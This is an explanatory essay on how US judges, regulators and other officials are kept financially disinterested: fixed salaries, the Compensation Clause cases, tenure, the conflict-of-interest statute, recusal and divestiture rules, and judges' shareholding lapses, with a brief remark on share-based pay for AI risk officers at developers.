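# Fixed salaries, tenure and trading bans for judges, regulators and central bankers, and whether AI risk officers could be paid the same way

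## How officials are kept free of a financial stake in their decisions

Officials who license power stations, approve medicines, set interest rates and decide lawsuits often make decisions worth millions or billions of dollars to other people. Governments generally want these officials to be financially disinterested, meaning that their decisions neither make nor lose them money. In the United States, the rules meant to ensure this developed piecemeal over two centuries. They include salaries fixed in advance, limits on dismissal, bans on owning certain shares, and a criminal statute that bars officials from taking part in matters in which they have money at stake.

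A doctor at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, might have to review a small company's only product. The trial results might be ambiguous, with the drug seeming to work but a few patients suffering liver damage. Approval would multiply the company's share price, and refusal might bankrupt it. Money could bias the doctor's judgement in several ways. The agency might pay a bonus for each approval, or for each refusal. A superior who wanted the drug on the market might threaten to fire the doctor. The doctor might own shares in the company or a competitor. Or the doctor might hope to work for the company in two years, at three times the pay, and not want to make enemies there.

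Each of these has a usual remedy. A fixed salary replaces the bonus with pay that is set in advance and does not vary with decisions, results or the employer's profits. Section 209 in the U.S. Code's *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2012), a chapter of the federal criminal law, adds that only the United States may pay a government employee's salary, so a company cannot top it up. Tenure protection counters the threat of dismissal by limiting when and why anyone can remove an office-holder. Its most common form is for-cause removal, which allows dismissal for stated reasons such as misconduct but not for disagreement. Two kinds of rules address shares. A holdings ban forbids officials to own certain assets, while a trading restriction, which is milder, governs when and how they may buy or sell assets they may lawfully own. Other rules address the hope of a later job by limiting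 what officials may do for a prospective employer, and what they may do for it after they move through the "revolving door" between regulators and the companies they regulate.

None of these remedies can replace the others. A doctor who has sold every share can still lose the post or want a job at the company, and one with a secure post and a fixed salary may still own a lot of the company's stock. One remedy can even strengthen a different incentive, since a modest fixed salary makes a well-paid later job more attractive. George Leef makes a related point about American public prosecutors in a review for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Prosecutors once earned a fee for each conviction and now draw salaries, but many still chase high-profile cases in the hope of winning higher office, an ambition that rules about pay or shares do not address.

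### From fees and bounties to salaries

Fixed salaries are fairly recent in American government. *Against the Profit Motive* (2013), by the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo, traces their history from 1780 to 1940. A review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, quotes the book's first-page list of how officials were once paid. Judges charged fees for transactions in their cases. District attorneys earned a fee for each criminal they convicted, and tax investigators took a percentage of the evasions they uncovered. Government doctors took a fee for each veteran's benefit application they decided. Diplomats could lawfully accept a "gift" from a foreign government on finalising a treaty.

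Parrillo sorts these payments into two kinds. Officers received facilitative payments for things a citizen wanted, such as title to a homestead, and bounties for things the citizen did not want, such as an arrest or a tax assessment.

Both fees and bounties had respectable defenders. Adam Smith, as Boston Review recounts, argued that courts funded by fees would compete for cases by being quick and impartial. Bounties began as a measure against corruption, as Parrillo explained in an interview for BackStory's history programme *A Century of Reform*. Local prosecutors found it easiest to ignore laws that their neighbours disliked, so legislatures paid them more to enforce those laws. A prosecutor might get $10 for a misdemeanour and $20 for an ordinary felony, but $50 or $100 for a conviction under the prohibition or gambling laws.

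Facilitative payments were abolished in two stages, according to the law professor Michael Ariens (2014), in a review of *Against the Profit Motive*. In the early nineteenth century, critics objected that an officer with a monopoly on land titles could overcharge the public, and that negotiated fees bypassed the legislature. Legislatures responded by listing the permitted fees, but the lists worked badly. Federal land officers once asked whether they could charge settlers who wanted help with their forms, and their superiors refused because Congress had not listed that fee. Many officers kept making private deals anyway. The second stage came around the turn of the twentieth century, when people began to see public land as scarce. Officers who earned a fee for granting homesteads had granted them freely, and Congress wanted them to grant fewer. Paying them a salary removed their financial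 reason to approve claims. The same logic would apply to a drug reviewer who received a bonus for each approval.

Bounties failed for another reason. They gave officials too strong an incentive to enforce the law. Customs officers earned "moieties", shares of the penalties they imposed on merchants, and they looked for every possible infraction. Revenue rose, but merchants who had once complied "willingly if loosely" turned to evasion. In Birmingham, Alabama, the police were paid partly by the arrest, and they arrested many black workers for gambling and similar offences. Workers left for places with less harassment, and local employers, short of labour, pressed the city until it dropped the payments. Parrillo argues that deterrence alone rarely secures obedience. People also obey because they regard officials as reasonably neutral, and an official who profits from each penalty does not look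 neutral. His evidence is therefore stronger on public trust than on whether salaried officials reach more accurate decisions.

Salaries did not remove money from enforcement altogether. Lemos and Minzner (2014) point out in *For-Profit Public Enforcement* that public enforcers still collect billions of dollars a year in penalties, and that some agencies keep part of what they collect, although individual officers no longer take a cut.

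### *Tumey v. Ohio*: a judge who earned nothing by acquitting

Payment by results lasted longest in minor courts, and the best-known case against it dates from Prohibition. The mayor of North College Hill, an Ohio village of 1,104 people, also tried liquor cases without a jury from across a county of more than half a million. One defendant, Ed Tumey, had possessed 35 gallons of alcoholic fruit juice, according to an Ohio Supreme Court abstract of *Tumey v. State* (1926). The mayor convicted him, imposed the minimum fine of $100 and ordered him to prison until he paid. The mayor received $12 in costs for hearing the case and would have received nothing if he had acquitted Tumey.

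The record in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) gives a full account of how fines were divided in an Ohio village. State law sent half of each fine to the state and half to the village. A village ordinance promised 15 per cent of the fine to the detectives who gathered the evidence and 10 per cent to the prosecuting attorney. From 11 May to 31 December 1923, the money was divided as follows:

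| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| State of Ohio | $8,992.50 |
| Village, for general use | $4,471.25 |
| Village safety fund | $2,697.25 |
| Deputy marshals, detectives and other staff | $2,697.75 |
| Prosecutor | $1,796.50 |
| Transport of prisoners, serving of writs and similar costs | $438.50 |
| Mayor, in fees and costs on top of salary | $696.35 |

At $12 a case, the mayor's share represents about 58 convictions. It came to roughly $100 a month.

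Ohio's lawyers argued that sums of this size would not sway a judge, that several states paid minor judges in the same way, and that Tumey was plainly guilty and had received the lowest possible fine. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for the Court, rejected these arguments. He held that a defendant is denied due process if the judge has a "direct, personal, substantial, pecuniary interest" in convicting. Taft accepted that some mayors would not let $12 affect them, but held that the law could not depend on finding such people. The test was whether the arrangement offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge". Tumey did not have to show that the mayor had given in to the temptation, and his guilt made no difference.

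Taft held that the mayor's official motive to raise money for the village also disqualified him, apart from his personal financial interest. As chief executive, the mayor was responsible for the village's finances, and the liquor court was a good source of revenue. When a majority of voters petitioned against the court, he replied that he would keep it going if the village needed the money.

Two later cases show how far the ruling goes. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction by a mayor-judge who drew a fixed salary, received no fees and shared power with a commission and a city manager. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the Court disqualified a mayor who also had a fixed salary and took no fees, because he was responsible for the village's finances and fines from his court supplied much of its income.

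The prosecutor and the detectives in North College Hill made more from the liquor cases than the mayor did, and Taft saw no constitutional objection to that. He wrote that a legislature may reward people for starting prosecutions but may not give the person who decides the case a stake in the result.

### The criminal statute on conflicts of interest

Congress passed the general American rule for officials outside the courts in 1962. It is a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (U.S. Code, 2009). An employee of the executive branch or of an independent agency commits an offence by taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which the employee knows he or she has a financial interest. Giving advice or a recommendation counts as taking part. The statute also covers the directors and staff of the Federal Reserve banks,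 the regional arms of the US central bank, but not judges or members of Congress. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or a business partner count as the employee's own, as do those of any company with which the employee is negotiating for a job. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the offence was wilful.

The scope of the conflict-of-interest law depends largely on the phrase "particular matter", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) defines as a matter focused on specific persons or on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". A regulation that applies only to meat-packing plants is a particular matter, but a safety rule for every employer in the country is not. A bill for broad health-care reform is also too general to count, although working out its section capping prescription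 drug prices is a particular matter.

The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the employee's interest. That requires a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss, though the amount does not matter. An effect that reaches the employee only through the general economy does not count as direct. These definitions cover the approval of a single company's drug but largely exclude a vote on interest rates, even though that vote may move the price of nearly everything the official owns.

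Many small holdings are exempt. An employee may own any amount of a diversified mutual fund, and up to $50,000 in funds that concentrate on the affected industry. For publicly traded shares in companies that are parties to a matter, the limit is $15,000, counting the holdings of a spouse and minor children. An employee who owns $8,000 of stock in a company bidding for a contract, and whose spouse owns another $8,000, therefore may not evaluate the bids. The Office of Government Ethics, which writes the ethics rules for the executive branch, raised this limit from $5,000 in its *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002). The limit is $25,000 for shares in a company that is affected by the matter but is not a party to it. A member of an FDA advisory committee may therefore review a new cancer drug while owning $20,000 of stock in the maker of the only rival drug. For general rules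 that affect a whole industry, the limits are $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation on the Closing of 22-0030-I Reserve Bank Trading Activity* (2024).

All these limits are based on a holding's value before the decision, however much the decision could change it. If approval tripled the share price of the small drug company, a reviewer with $15,000 of its stock would gain $30,000, and section 208 alone would not prevent this. An agency can prevent it by banning such holdings itself, because the exemptions do not cover shares that an agency has forbidden. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of an employee at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, who buys $2,000 of bank stock in breach of the office's rules and therefore cannot rely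 on the $15,000 exemption.

### Stepping aside, selling, or getting permission

An official with too large a financial interest in a matter can stay out of it, which is called recusal. This usually requires only telling whoever assigned the work, and most employees need not put it in writing. Recusal works well for a conflict that comes up once, but if a specialist has a stake in a company that comes before the agency every month, the agency loses the person it hired for the job.

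The alternative is divestiture, or selling the asset. An official may sell voluntarily, and an agency may order a sale if the asset conflicts substantially with the official's duties.

An official who sets up a blind trust hands assets to an independent trustee, who buys and sells without telling the official what the trust holds. Because the official knows what went in, federal rules under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978 treat the original assets as a continuing conflict until the trustee has sold them or their value has fallen below $1,000. If an official's wealth is mostly one company's shares, a blind trust changes little until the trustee sells them.

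Finally, an employee with a financial interest in a matter can seek a waiver to work on it. The employee must disclose the interest in full, and the official responsible for the employee's appointment must certify in writing, in advance, that it is not substantial enough to affect the employee's work. The test is looser for members of advisory committees, for whom the appointing official need only find that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. Much therefore depends on the appointing official's judgment. The public can request copies of waivers, with some information removed. In July 2026 Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* relayed a report that the government had allowed an investigator at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, to keep shares in companies under investigation. The investigator's name was redacted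 in the released document.

An official who is required to sell an asset may owe capital gains tax at a time they did not choose. Section 1043 of the US tax code lets officials defer this tax if they obtain a government document called a certificate of divestiture. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, explains the procedure to its staff in its *Overview of the Prohibited Securities Rule and Certificates of Divestiture* (2021). Employees must obtain the certificate before selling, and must put the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days.

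Suppose an employee bought shares for $20,000 that are now worth $100,000. Selling them without a certificate produces a taxable gain of $80,000, so at a rate of 15 per cent the employee owes $12,000 and has $88,000 left to invest. With a certificate, the employee can move the whole $100,000 into a diversified fund and owe nothing that year. The tax is deferred, because the fund is treated for tax purposes as having cost the original $20,000. If the employee later sells the fund for $130,000, the taxable gain is $110,000 and the tax is $16,500. If the employee reinvests only $70,000 of the original $100,000, tax on the other $30,000 is due immediately.

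The certificate does not help an employee who sells at a loss, and it is usually unnecessary for assets in a retirement account, where a sale triggers no capital gains tax. Temporary government employees, who serve no more than 130 days in a year, cannot get one. This group includes most outside experts on advisory committees.

Prosecutions under section 208 are rare. TRAC, a group that compiles federal enforcement records, showed two for fiscal year 2026 in its online copy of the U.S. Code, with the year not quite over. The low count doesn't show whether officials mostly comply or prosecutors seldom look. Ethics officers inside each agency do most of the daily work of preventing conflicts of interest, reading disclosure forms and telling people what to sell. The Campaign Legal Center's *The Documented Decline of Ethics and Accountability in Federal Agencies*, an advocacy group's analysis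 of compliance data, found that those offices have become significantly less effective since the second Trump administration began.

AI risk officers, whose job at an AI developer includes judging whether a model is safe enough to train further or release, may also have a financial stake in their decisions. Developers usually pay them partly in shares, so advising against a release may reduce the value of their own pay.

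## Federal judges: guaranteed pay, life tenure and the right to own shares

Federal judges have stronger guarantees of pay and tenure than almost any other American officials. Congress cannot cut their salaries, and it can remove them only by impeachment. But they may own shares in companies that appear in their courts if they stay out of those companies' cases. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that 131 judges had failed to do so.

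The guarantees cover judges of the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts, who are called Article III judges after the part of the Constitution that provides for them. Magistrate and bankruptcy judges, who handle much of the routine work, serve fixed terms, and the Constitution does not protect their pay.

### The argument for fixed pay

The Stuart kings of England could dismiss judges who displeased them. Parliament responded with the Act of Settlement of 1701, under which judges would serve during good behaviour and the law would fix their salaries. A 1760 statute barred cuts to a judge's salary while the judge remained in office. Judges in the American colonies at first had the same protection, but in 1761 the king made them serve at his pleasure. The Declaration of Independence lists this among the colonists' grievances. Chief Justice Warren Burger traced this history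 in *United States v. Will* (1980), the leading U.S. Supreme Court case on judges' pay.

Alexander Hamilton made the American case for guaranteed pay and life tenure in 1788, in essays urging New York to ratify the Constitution. In *The Federalist 78* he called the courts by far the weakest branch of government, because the executive commands the army and the legislature controls the money, while judges have only their judgement. He argued that judges who needed reappointment every few years would try to please whoever reappointed them. In *The Federalist 79* he wrote that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will", so life tenure would not be enough if the legislature could still cut judges' pay.

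Article III provides that judges "shall hold their Offices during good Behaviour" and receive "a Compensation, which shall not be diminished during their Continuance in Office". In practice, good behaviour means life tenure. Removal requires a majority of the House of Representatives to impeach and two thirds of the Senate to convict. The Senate removed only eight judges between 1804 and 2010. Since the Senate acquitted Justice Samuel Chase in 1805, Congress has generally accepted that an unpopular ruling is not a ground for removal.

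The framers first planned to forbid raises as well as cuts in judges' pay. Gouverneur Morris persuaded them to allow raises, because inflation could make any fixed sum inadequate. James Madison objected that judges might defer to Congress when it was considering a raise, and suggested tying salaries to the price of wheat. Morris replied that the value of wheat could change too. Burger thought the delegates may also have remembered Virginia's unhappy attempt to pay its clergy in tobacco.

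The Compensation Clause therefore stops Congress from punishing judges with pay cuts but lets it reward them with raises. Entin and Jensen (2006) call the Clause incomplete for this reason in *Taxation, Compensation, and Judicial Independence*. They add that Congress can show its displeasure by cutting the courts' budget, or by letting judges' pay stagnate while other federal employees get raises. But Congress sets salaries by rank, so all district judges earn the same and Congress cannot easily use a raise to reward one of them for a particular ruling.

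### *United States v. Will*: when a raise becomes part of a salary

A 1975 law gave judges and other senior officials the same raise each October as ordinary civil servants. Congress then blocked or reduced the raise for senior officials four years in a row. Thirteen district judges sued, and the Supreme Court held that Congress had acted unlawfully in two of the four years.

| Date the raise was due | Size of raise | What Congress did | Date the president signed | Ruling |
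|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 1976 | 4.8% | Cancelled it | 1 October 1976 | Unlawful |
| 1 October 1977 | 7.1% | Cancelled it | 11 July 1977 | Lawful |
| 1 October 1978 | 5.5% | Blocked it for a year | 30 September 1978 | Lawful |
| 1 October 1979 | 12.9% | Reduced it to 5.5% | 12 October 1979 | Unlawful |

The Court held that a raise "vests", or becomes irreversible, only when it takes effect as part of the pay then due. Until then, Congress may cancel it. The president signed the 1977 cancellation almost three months before the raise was due and the 1978 cancellation one day before, so neither law took away pay that judges were already earning.

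The 1976 raise lifted a district judge's salary from $42,000 to $44,000 at the start of 1 October, a few hours before President Ford signed Congress's bill cancelling it. The government asked the Court to treat the bill as if he had signed it at the start of the day, but the Court refused. Little money was at stake, because a larger raise replaced this one in March 1977.

The 1979 case involved more money. The 5.5 per cent raise that Congress had blocked for a year took effect together with a new 7 per cent raise, for a compounded increase of 12.9 per cent. A district judge's salary rose from $54,500 to about $61,500. Eleven days later, Congress limited the increase to 5.5 per cent, which would have cut the salary to about $57,500.

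The government pointed out that the freezes had also applied to members of Congress and senior executive officials, so nobody had singled out the judges. Burger replied that the Constitution makes no exception for cuts that treat everyone alike. Congress may therefore cut other federal salaries by 5 per cent in a budget crisis, but not those of sitting Article III judges.

Every judge who could have heard the case, including the justices, had money at stake, so recusal would have left nobody to decide it. The Court relied on the Rule of Necessity, a doctrine that a judge with an interest must hear a case if nobody else can. The earliest recorded example dates from 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford judged a case to which he was a party. The law professor Adrian Vermeule, whom Entin and Jensen cite, has warned that judges have a financial interest in reading the clause broadly. A company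 that paid all its staff in shares would face the same difficulty, because an employee who stepped aside from a decision could only hand it to another shareholder.

### General taxes and taxes on judges

A tax also reduces a judge's take-home pay, and the Supreme Court took most of a century to settle whether a tax "diminishes" a salary. In *Evans v. Gore* (1920), the Court exempted a sitting judge from the federal income tax. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that a tax everyone pays cannot be used to attack judges. In 1925 the Court extended the exemption to judges who took office after the tax began, but it reversed itself on that point in *O'Malley v. Woodrough* (1939). In a passage quoted in Justia's *Compensation*, the Court reasoned that judges are also citizens and that their office does not excuse them from "sharing with their fellow citizens the material burden of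 the government".

In *United States v. Hatter* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal judges had to pay the Medicare tax and overruled what remained of *Evans*. The tax, which funds health insurance for older people, was one of two payroll taxes that Congress had extended to federal employees in the early 1980s. It took between 1.30 and 1.45 per cent of salary and applied to all federal employees, as it already did to most other workers. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that a general tax affects pay only indirectly, and that there is almost no chance that Congress would use one as a disguised attempt to influence judges.

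Congress treated the tax for Social Security, the public pension system, differently. It let about 96 per cent of existing federal employees choose whether to join. The other 4 per cent, mainly senior officials and judges, had to join, but those already contributing to a government pension could reduce their contributions to offset the new tax. Judges paid nothing towards their own pensions, so they had no contributions to reduce. They were almost the only existing federal employees whose total deductions went up, by about $2,000 a year. Of active judges, 95 per cent had already earned Social Security benefits in earlier jobs.

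The Court held that Congress could not impose this tax on judges already in office. Breyer accepted that Congress had meant no harm, but he did not require proof of hostility, which would be hard to find and unpleasant to look for. A general raise for judges in 1984 did not make up for the tax either. Breyer explained that if Congress cut some judges' pay by 20 per cent and later raised all judges' pay by 30 per cent, the first group would still be 20 per cent behind the rest.

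Entin and Jensen agree with the Medicare ruling but doubt the one on Social Security. They argue that the clause is meant to keep judges independent, not to preserve their after-tax income, and that the Social Security tax did not threaten their independence.

### *Beer v. United States* and promised raises

After *Will*, Congress could still cancel a promised raise if it acted before the due date. In the Ethics Reform Act of 1989, Congress made a more specific promise, but in exchange it barred judges from accepting speaking fees and limited their other outside earnings. In 1987, 400 of the 935 active and semi-retired judges had reported outside income, and more than half reported between $16,624 and $39,500. A district judge's salary was then $89,500.

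In return, judges were to receive an automatic raise whenever ordinary civil servants got one. The raise would equal the annual increase in a published index of private-sector wages minus half a percentage point, but could not fall below zero or exceed 5 per cent. If the index rose by 3.5 per cent, for example, judges would get 3 per cent.

Congress nevertheless blocked the raises for fiscal years 1995, 1996, 1997 and 1999, although ordinary civil servants received theirs each time. Judges also missed raises in 2007 and 2010, because Congress believed that an older statute required it to approve each judicial raise separately. Six current and former judges sued, and in *Beer v. United States* (2012) the Federal Circuit, a specialised appeals court, ruled for them by ten votes to two.

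The majority distinguished *Will* on two grounds. First, the 1975 law had left the size of each raise to officials' discretion, while the 1989 formula was mechanical. Second, judges had given up outside income in exchange for the 1989 promise, so a lawyer considering leaving private practice for the bench could reasonably rely on it. Congress could still change the formula for future judges. The court did not need to rely on the Constitution for the 2007 and 2010 raises, because it found that Congress had misread the older statute.

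Judge Timothy Dyk, dissenting, thought judges were underpaid and the result was fair, but he believed *Will* had already settled the question. In that case, the Supreme Court had also described the 1975 raises as automatic, yet it allowed Congress to cancel one the day before it was due. Dyk's reading of *Will* is the better one, because the rule in that case depended on when a raise took effect, not on how exact the promise was. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2013, as SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Beer* records, so the judges' victory stood. A later order extended it to other Article III judges, and a district judge's salary rose from $174,000 to $197,100. A further 1 per cent raise followed in January 2014.

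### How inflation cuts pay lawfully

Neither case protects judges from inflation when Congress has not promised them raises. A district judge earned $40,000 in 1969 and the same amount in 1974, according to the salary history on U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. The consumer price index rose by about a third over those years, so the salary lost about a quarter of its purchasing power, even though Congress could not have cut it directly.

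Inflation still reduces judges' real pay. District judges earned $247,400 in 2025 and $249,900 in 2026, a raise of 1 per cent, while prices rose by nearly 3 per cent during 2025. The 1989 promise does not prevent this, because the law now caps judges' raises at the percentage that ordinary civil servants receive, and the president can hold that down by citing serious economic conditions. If raises of 1 per cent and inflation of 3 per cent continued for ten years, a judge's real pay would fall by about 18 per cent without breaching the clause. The $40,000 salary of 1969 would be worth roughly $350,000 in 2025 money, about $100,000 more than district judges earned that year.

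The clause and the lawsuits have still made a difference. From 2009 to 2013, district judges and members of Congress both earned $174,000. Congress has kept refusing its own raises, and its members still earned $174,000 in January 2026, according to the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes. By then, district judges earned 44 per cent more.

### Whether pay and tenure affect judges' decisions

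Courts and commentators give two reasons for protecting judges' pay. The first, which Hamilton gave, is to keep judges independent. The second is that good lawyers may refuse to become judges if the pay is poor or uncertain. Chief Justice John Roberts relied heavily on the need to recruit and retain judges in his annual report for 2006, in which he called the failure to raise their pay a constitutional crisis.

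The evidence that higher salaries improve judging is weak. In *Are Judges Overpaid?* (2009), Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati and Eric Posner compared judges on the highest courts of the American states, whose salaries differ widely. They measured how many opinions each judge published, how often courts in other states cited them, and how readily the judge disagreed with colleagues of the same political party. Better-paid judges did not perform noticeably better. In *Should We Pay Federal Circuit Judges More?* (2008), Scott Baker compared federal appeals judges by how much money they had given up to join the bench. These judges earn the same everywhere, but partners in law firms earn much more in some cities than in others. Judges who had given up more money behaved much like the rest.

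Both studies compare judges whose salaries were already secure. They suggest that paying judges more would not improve their work much, but they cannot show how judges would respond to a threatened pay cut. The Compensation Clause has largely prevented that from being tested at the federal level.

The evidence on tenure is much better, because most states require judges to win elections or seek reappointment. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon studied 22,095 Pennsylvania criminal cases from the 1990s. Trial judges there face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, and their sentences for violent crimes grew longer as the vote approached. Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of extra prison time to this effect. In *Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (2013), Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman found a similar cycle in Washington State, where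 sentences for serious crimes were about 10 per cent longer at the end of a judge's term than at the beginning. Both studies follow sentencing through judges' terms, so permanent differences between harsh and lenient judges are unlikely to explain the results.

Governors and legislatures, like voters, can put pressure on judges. Joanna Shepherd examined nearly all state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998. In *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* (2009), she found something close to what Hamilton feared: judges who needed a governor or legislature to reappoint them voted disproportionately for those branches of government when they were parties to a case. In a companion article that year, *The Influence of Retention Politics on Judges' Voting*, she found that judges' votes tended to follow the politics of whoever would decide on their next term, and that the pattern largely disappeared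 among judges nearing mandatory retirement.

These studies show that people decide differently when they will soon face a vote on whether they keep their jobs. They don't show that life tenure produces better decisions, since a longer prison sentence is not necessarily a worse one. For a post whose holder must be able to give unwelcome answers, the studies support secure tenure more strongly than high pay.

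### Canada and the European Union

Other countries protect judges' pay without forbidding every cut. In the 1990s several Canadian provinces cut provincial judges' pay as part of wider deficit reduction. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled on these cuts in its 1997 reference on judges' remuneration, which Entin and Jensen cite for its discussion of independent commissions. The court held that a province may raise, freeze or cut judges' pay only after consulting an independent commission. The government may reject the commission's advice if it gives reasons, which a court can review. Judges may not bargain with the government over pay, and their salaries may not fall below a basic minimum.

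The Court of Justice of the European Union also allows cuts to judges' pay. In 2018 it upheld a temporary pay cut for judges on Portugal's Court of Auditors, because the cut applied widely across the public sector and served to reduce the state's deficit. In 2025, in cases from Poland and Lithuania, the court set out more detailed conditions. The law must set judges' pay by objective and transparent rules, at a level that matches the importance of their work. A government may depart from its usual formula for a public interest such as reducing a deficit, but the measure must be necessary, proportionate and temporary, and must not single out judges.

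Congress could not constitutionally have applied Portugal's pay cut to sitting Article III judges. The European court, however, considers whether pay is adequate, which doesn't matter under the American clause. The American rule is easier to enforce, because anyone can tell whether a salary has gone down, but it lets inflation reduce the real value of judges' pay.

### Judges may own shares

The constitutional rules stop the government from using pay or dismissal to influence a judge, but they do not cover a judge's private investments. For those, Congress relies on recusal under section 455 of title 28 of the U.S. Code rather than a ban on holdings. Since 1974, according to the ABA Journal's *131 federal judges oversaw cases involving companies*, the law has required judges to stay out of any case in which they, their spouse or their minor child has a financial interest in a party, "however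 small".

The rule on direct holdings in a party is stricter for judges than for executive officials, who have a $15,000 exemption. A judge who owns even one share must step aside, and the parties cannot waive the conflict. Diversified mutual funds generally do not count. A judge who discovers a shareholding after doing substantial work on a case may sometimes sell the shares and continue, unless the outcome could substantially affect their value.

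The rule depends on judges knowing what they own and checking it against every new case. In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation of how well they did this. Fix the Court (2022), a group that campaigns for more open courts, explains that the investigation used annual financial disclosure reports that the Free Law Project, a non-profit, had collected over several years. The reporters compared the holdings that judges had disclosed for 2010 to 2018 with the names of companies in court dockets. They found that 131 judges had taken part in 685 cases in which they or their families held shares in a party, and the count later rose.

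The Hill's *131 federal judges failed to recuse themselves* reports that about two thirds of federal district judges had disclosed holdings of individual shares, and that roughly one in five of these had heard at least one case involving a company whose shares they held. A member of Congress told the House that more than 60 judges had traded shares in a company while its case was before them, and that some had made a profit (Congressional Record, 2022).

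About two thirds of the rulings in the affected cases favoured the judge's financial interest. This is not good evidence of bias, because large companies have skilled lawyers and often win in federal court, especially when they ask a judge to dismiss a claim. A test for bias would need to compare how often the same companies won similar motions before judges who held none of their shares. The judges still broke the recusal rule, which applies whether or not their shares influenced them. *Tumey v. Ohio* rested on a similar principle.

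Some judges said they had not known about the conflict. Others wrongly believed that the law did not apply if the holding was small, a money manager ran the account, or they had played only a minor part in the case. After the newspaper contacted them, 56 judges arranged for the parties to be told, The Daily Beast's *131 Judges Broke Law by Overseeing Cases With Conflict of Interest* reported.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote in his report for 2021 that the 685 cases made up less than 0.03 per cent of the 2.5 million civil cases filed over the period. That comparison is too generous, because most of the 2.5 million cases involved no company in which the judge held shares, so the judge could not have broken the rule. A more useful figure would be the share of conflicts in which judges failed to step aside, which can't be calculated from Roberts's number or the newspaper's.

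Journalists had found similar lapses before. The courts introduced software to screen for conflicts after a *Washington Post* investigation in 2006, according to Northeastern University's *Federal judges' financial conflicts add to mistrust of the judicial system*. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, later reviewed three years of disclosures from 255 of the 258 federal appeals judges and found 24 cases in which a judge owned stock in a party. One judge had sat on four of them and said his family's trusts were too complicated for him to know what they held, according to The Daily Beast's *Law Breaking Judges Took Cases That Could Make Them Even Richer*. The courts were already using the software by then, but it can only catch holdings that someone has entered.

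### The Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act

Congress responded to the *Journal*'s findings in May 2022 with the Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act, which made judges' holdings easier to see but did not change their right to own shares. Albert Diaz, the chief judge of a federal appeals court, and the law lecturer Steven Alagna explain the changes in *The Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act* (2023).

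Judges already had to file an annual report of their investments. Anyone who wanted to read one had to ask the courts' administrative office, which gave the requester's name to the judge. A lawyer with a case before that judge might well have preferred not to ask. The Act required the courts to put the reports in a searchable online database, which opened in November 2022.

The Act also made judges report most purchases and sales of individual securities worth more than $1,000, whether the securities belong to them, their spouses or their dependent children. The report is due 30 days after the judge learns of the trade or 45 days after the trade, whichever comes first. If a broker sells shares on 1 January and the judge finds out on 1 February, the deadline is 15 February. A late report can cost the judge $200.

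Disclosure still does not reveal every conflict. Diaz and Alagna give the example of a judge whose ten-year-old daughter receives $50 of stock for her birthday. The judge must stay out of any case involving the company, but does not have to report the stock because it is worth less than $1,000, so nobody else could check for the conflict.

The courts also have 90 days after the filing deadline to post a report of a trade, so about four and a half months can lawfully pass before the public sees it. Law360's *Judges' Financial Disclosures Missing In Big Business Courts* found several reports that took a year to appear. By then, a lawsuit may be over, or the judge may have already made the important rulings.

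The courts have also been slow to post the annual reports, which judges must file by 15 May and the courts must publish by 13 August. In *It's Disclosure Deadline Day* (2025), Fix the Court counted 616 reports online on the 2025 deadline, covering 26 per cent of an estimated 2,369 judges. A year later, in *The Judiciary Posted Only Half of the Required Disclosures* (2026), it found 1,184 reports, covering 49.6 per cent of 2,388 judges. Full compliance on the deadline would be about 90 per cent, since up to a tenth of judges get extensions. About 13 per cent of the reports due online in August 2025 were still missing a year later.

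Judges are mostly not to blame for this delay, which comes mainly between filing and publication. The Judicial Conference of the United States (2026), which sets policy for the federal courts, reported that by mid-December 2025 it had received 3,839 of the 3,873 reports due for 2024 in its old filing system, and 704 of 753 in the new one. These totals include court employees as well as judges. Fix the Court blames a shortage of staff, the time spent reviewing judges' requests to black out details, and the move to the new system. Congress gave the courts no extra money for the work and set no penalty for missing the deadline. The new system has operated nationwide since January 2026, which may help explain the improvement that year.

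Some members of Congress want to go further. A bill described by Senator Schiff's office (2026) would require all federal judges, including the justices, to put their own and their families' covered investments into blind trusts within 90 days of taking office. As with other officials' blind trusts, this would not end conflicts until the trustee sold the original assets. A simpler measure would be to ban judges from owning individual shares. About a third of district judges already appeared to own none, and the rest need not face a large tax bill, since judges have been able to obtain certificates of divestiture since 2006.

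## Nuclear regulators: a published list of forbidden securities

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, bans its senior officials and much of its technical staff from owning shares or bonds in the companies that run, build or fuel reactors, and it publishes a list of those companies. Congress has not imposed this kind of ban on judges. A 2021 audit found that the NRC had kept poor track of whether its staff complied. The ban also does not protect officials from dismissal. In June 2025 President Trump fired one of the five commissioners about four years before his term was due to end.

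### Who may not own what

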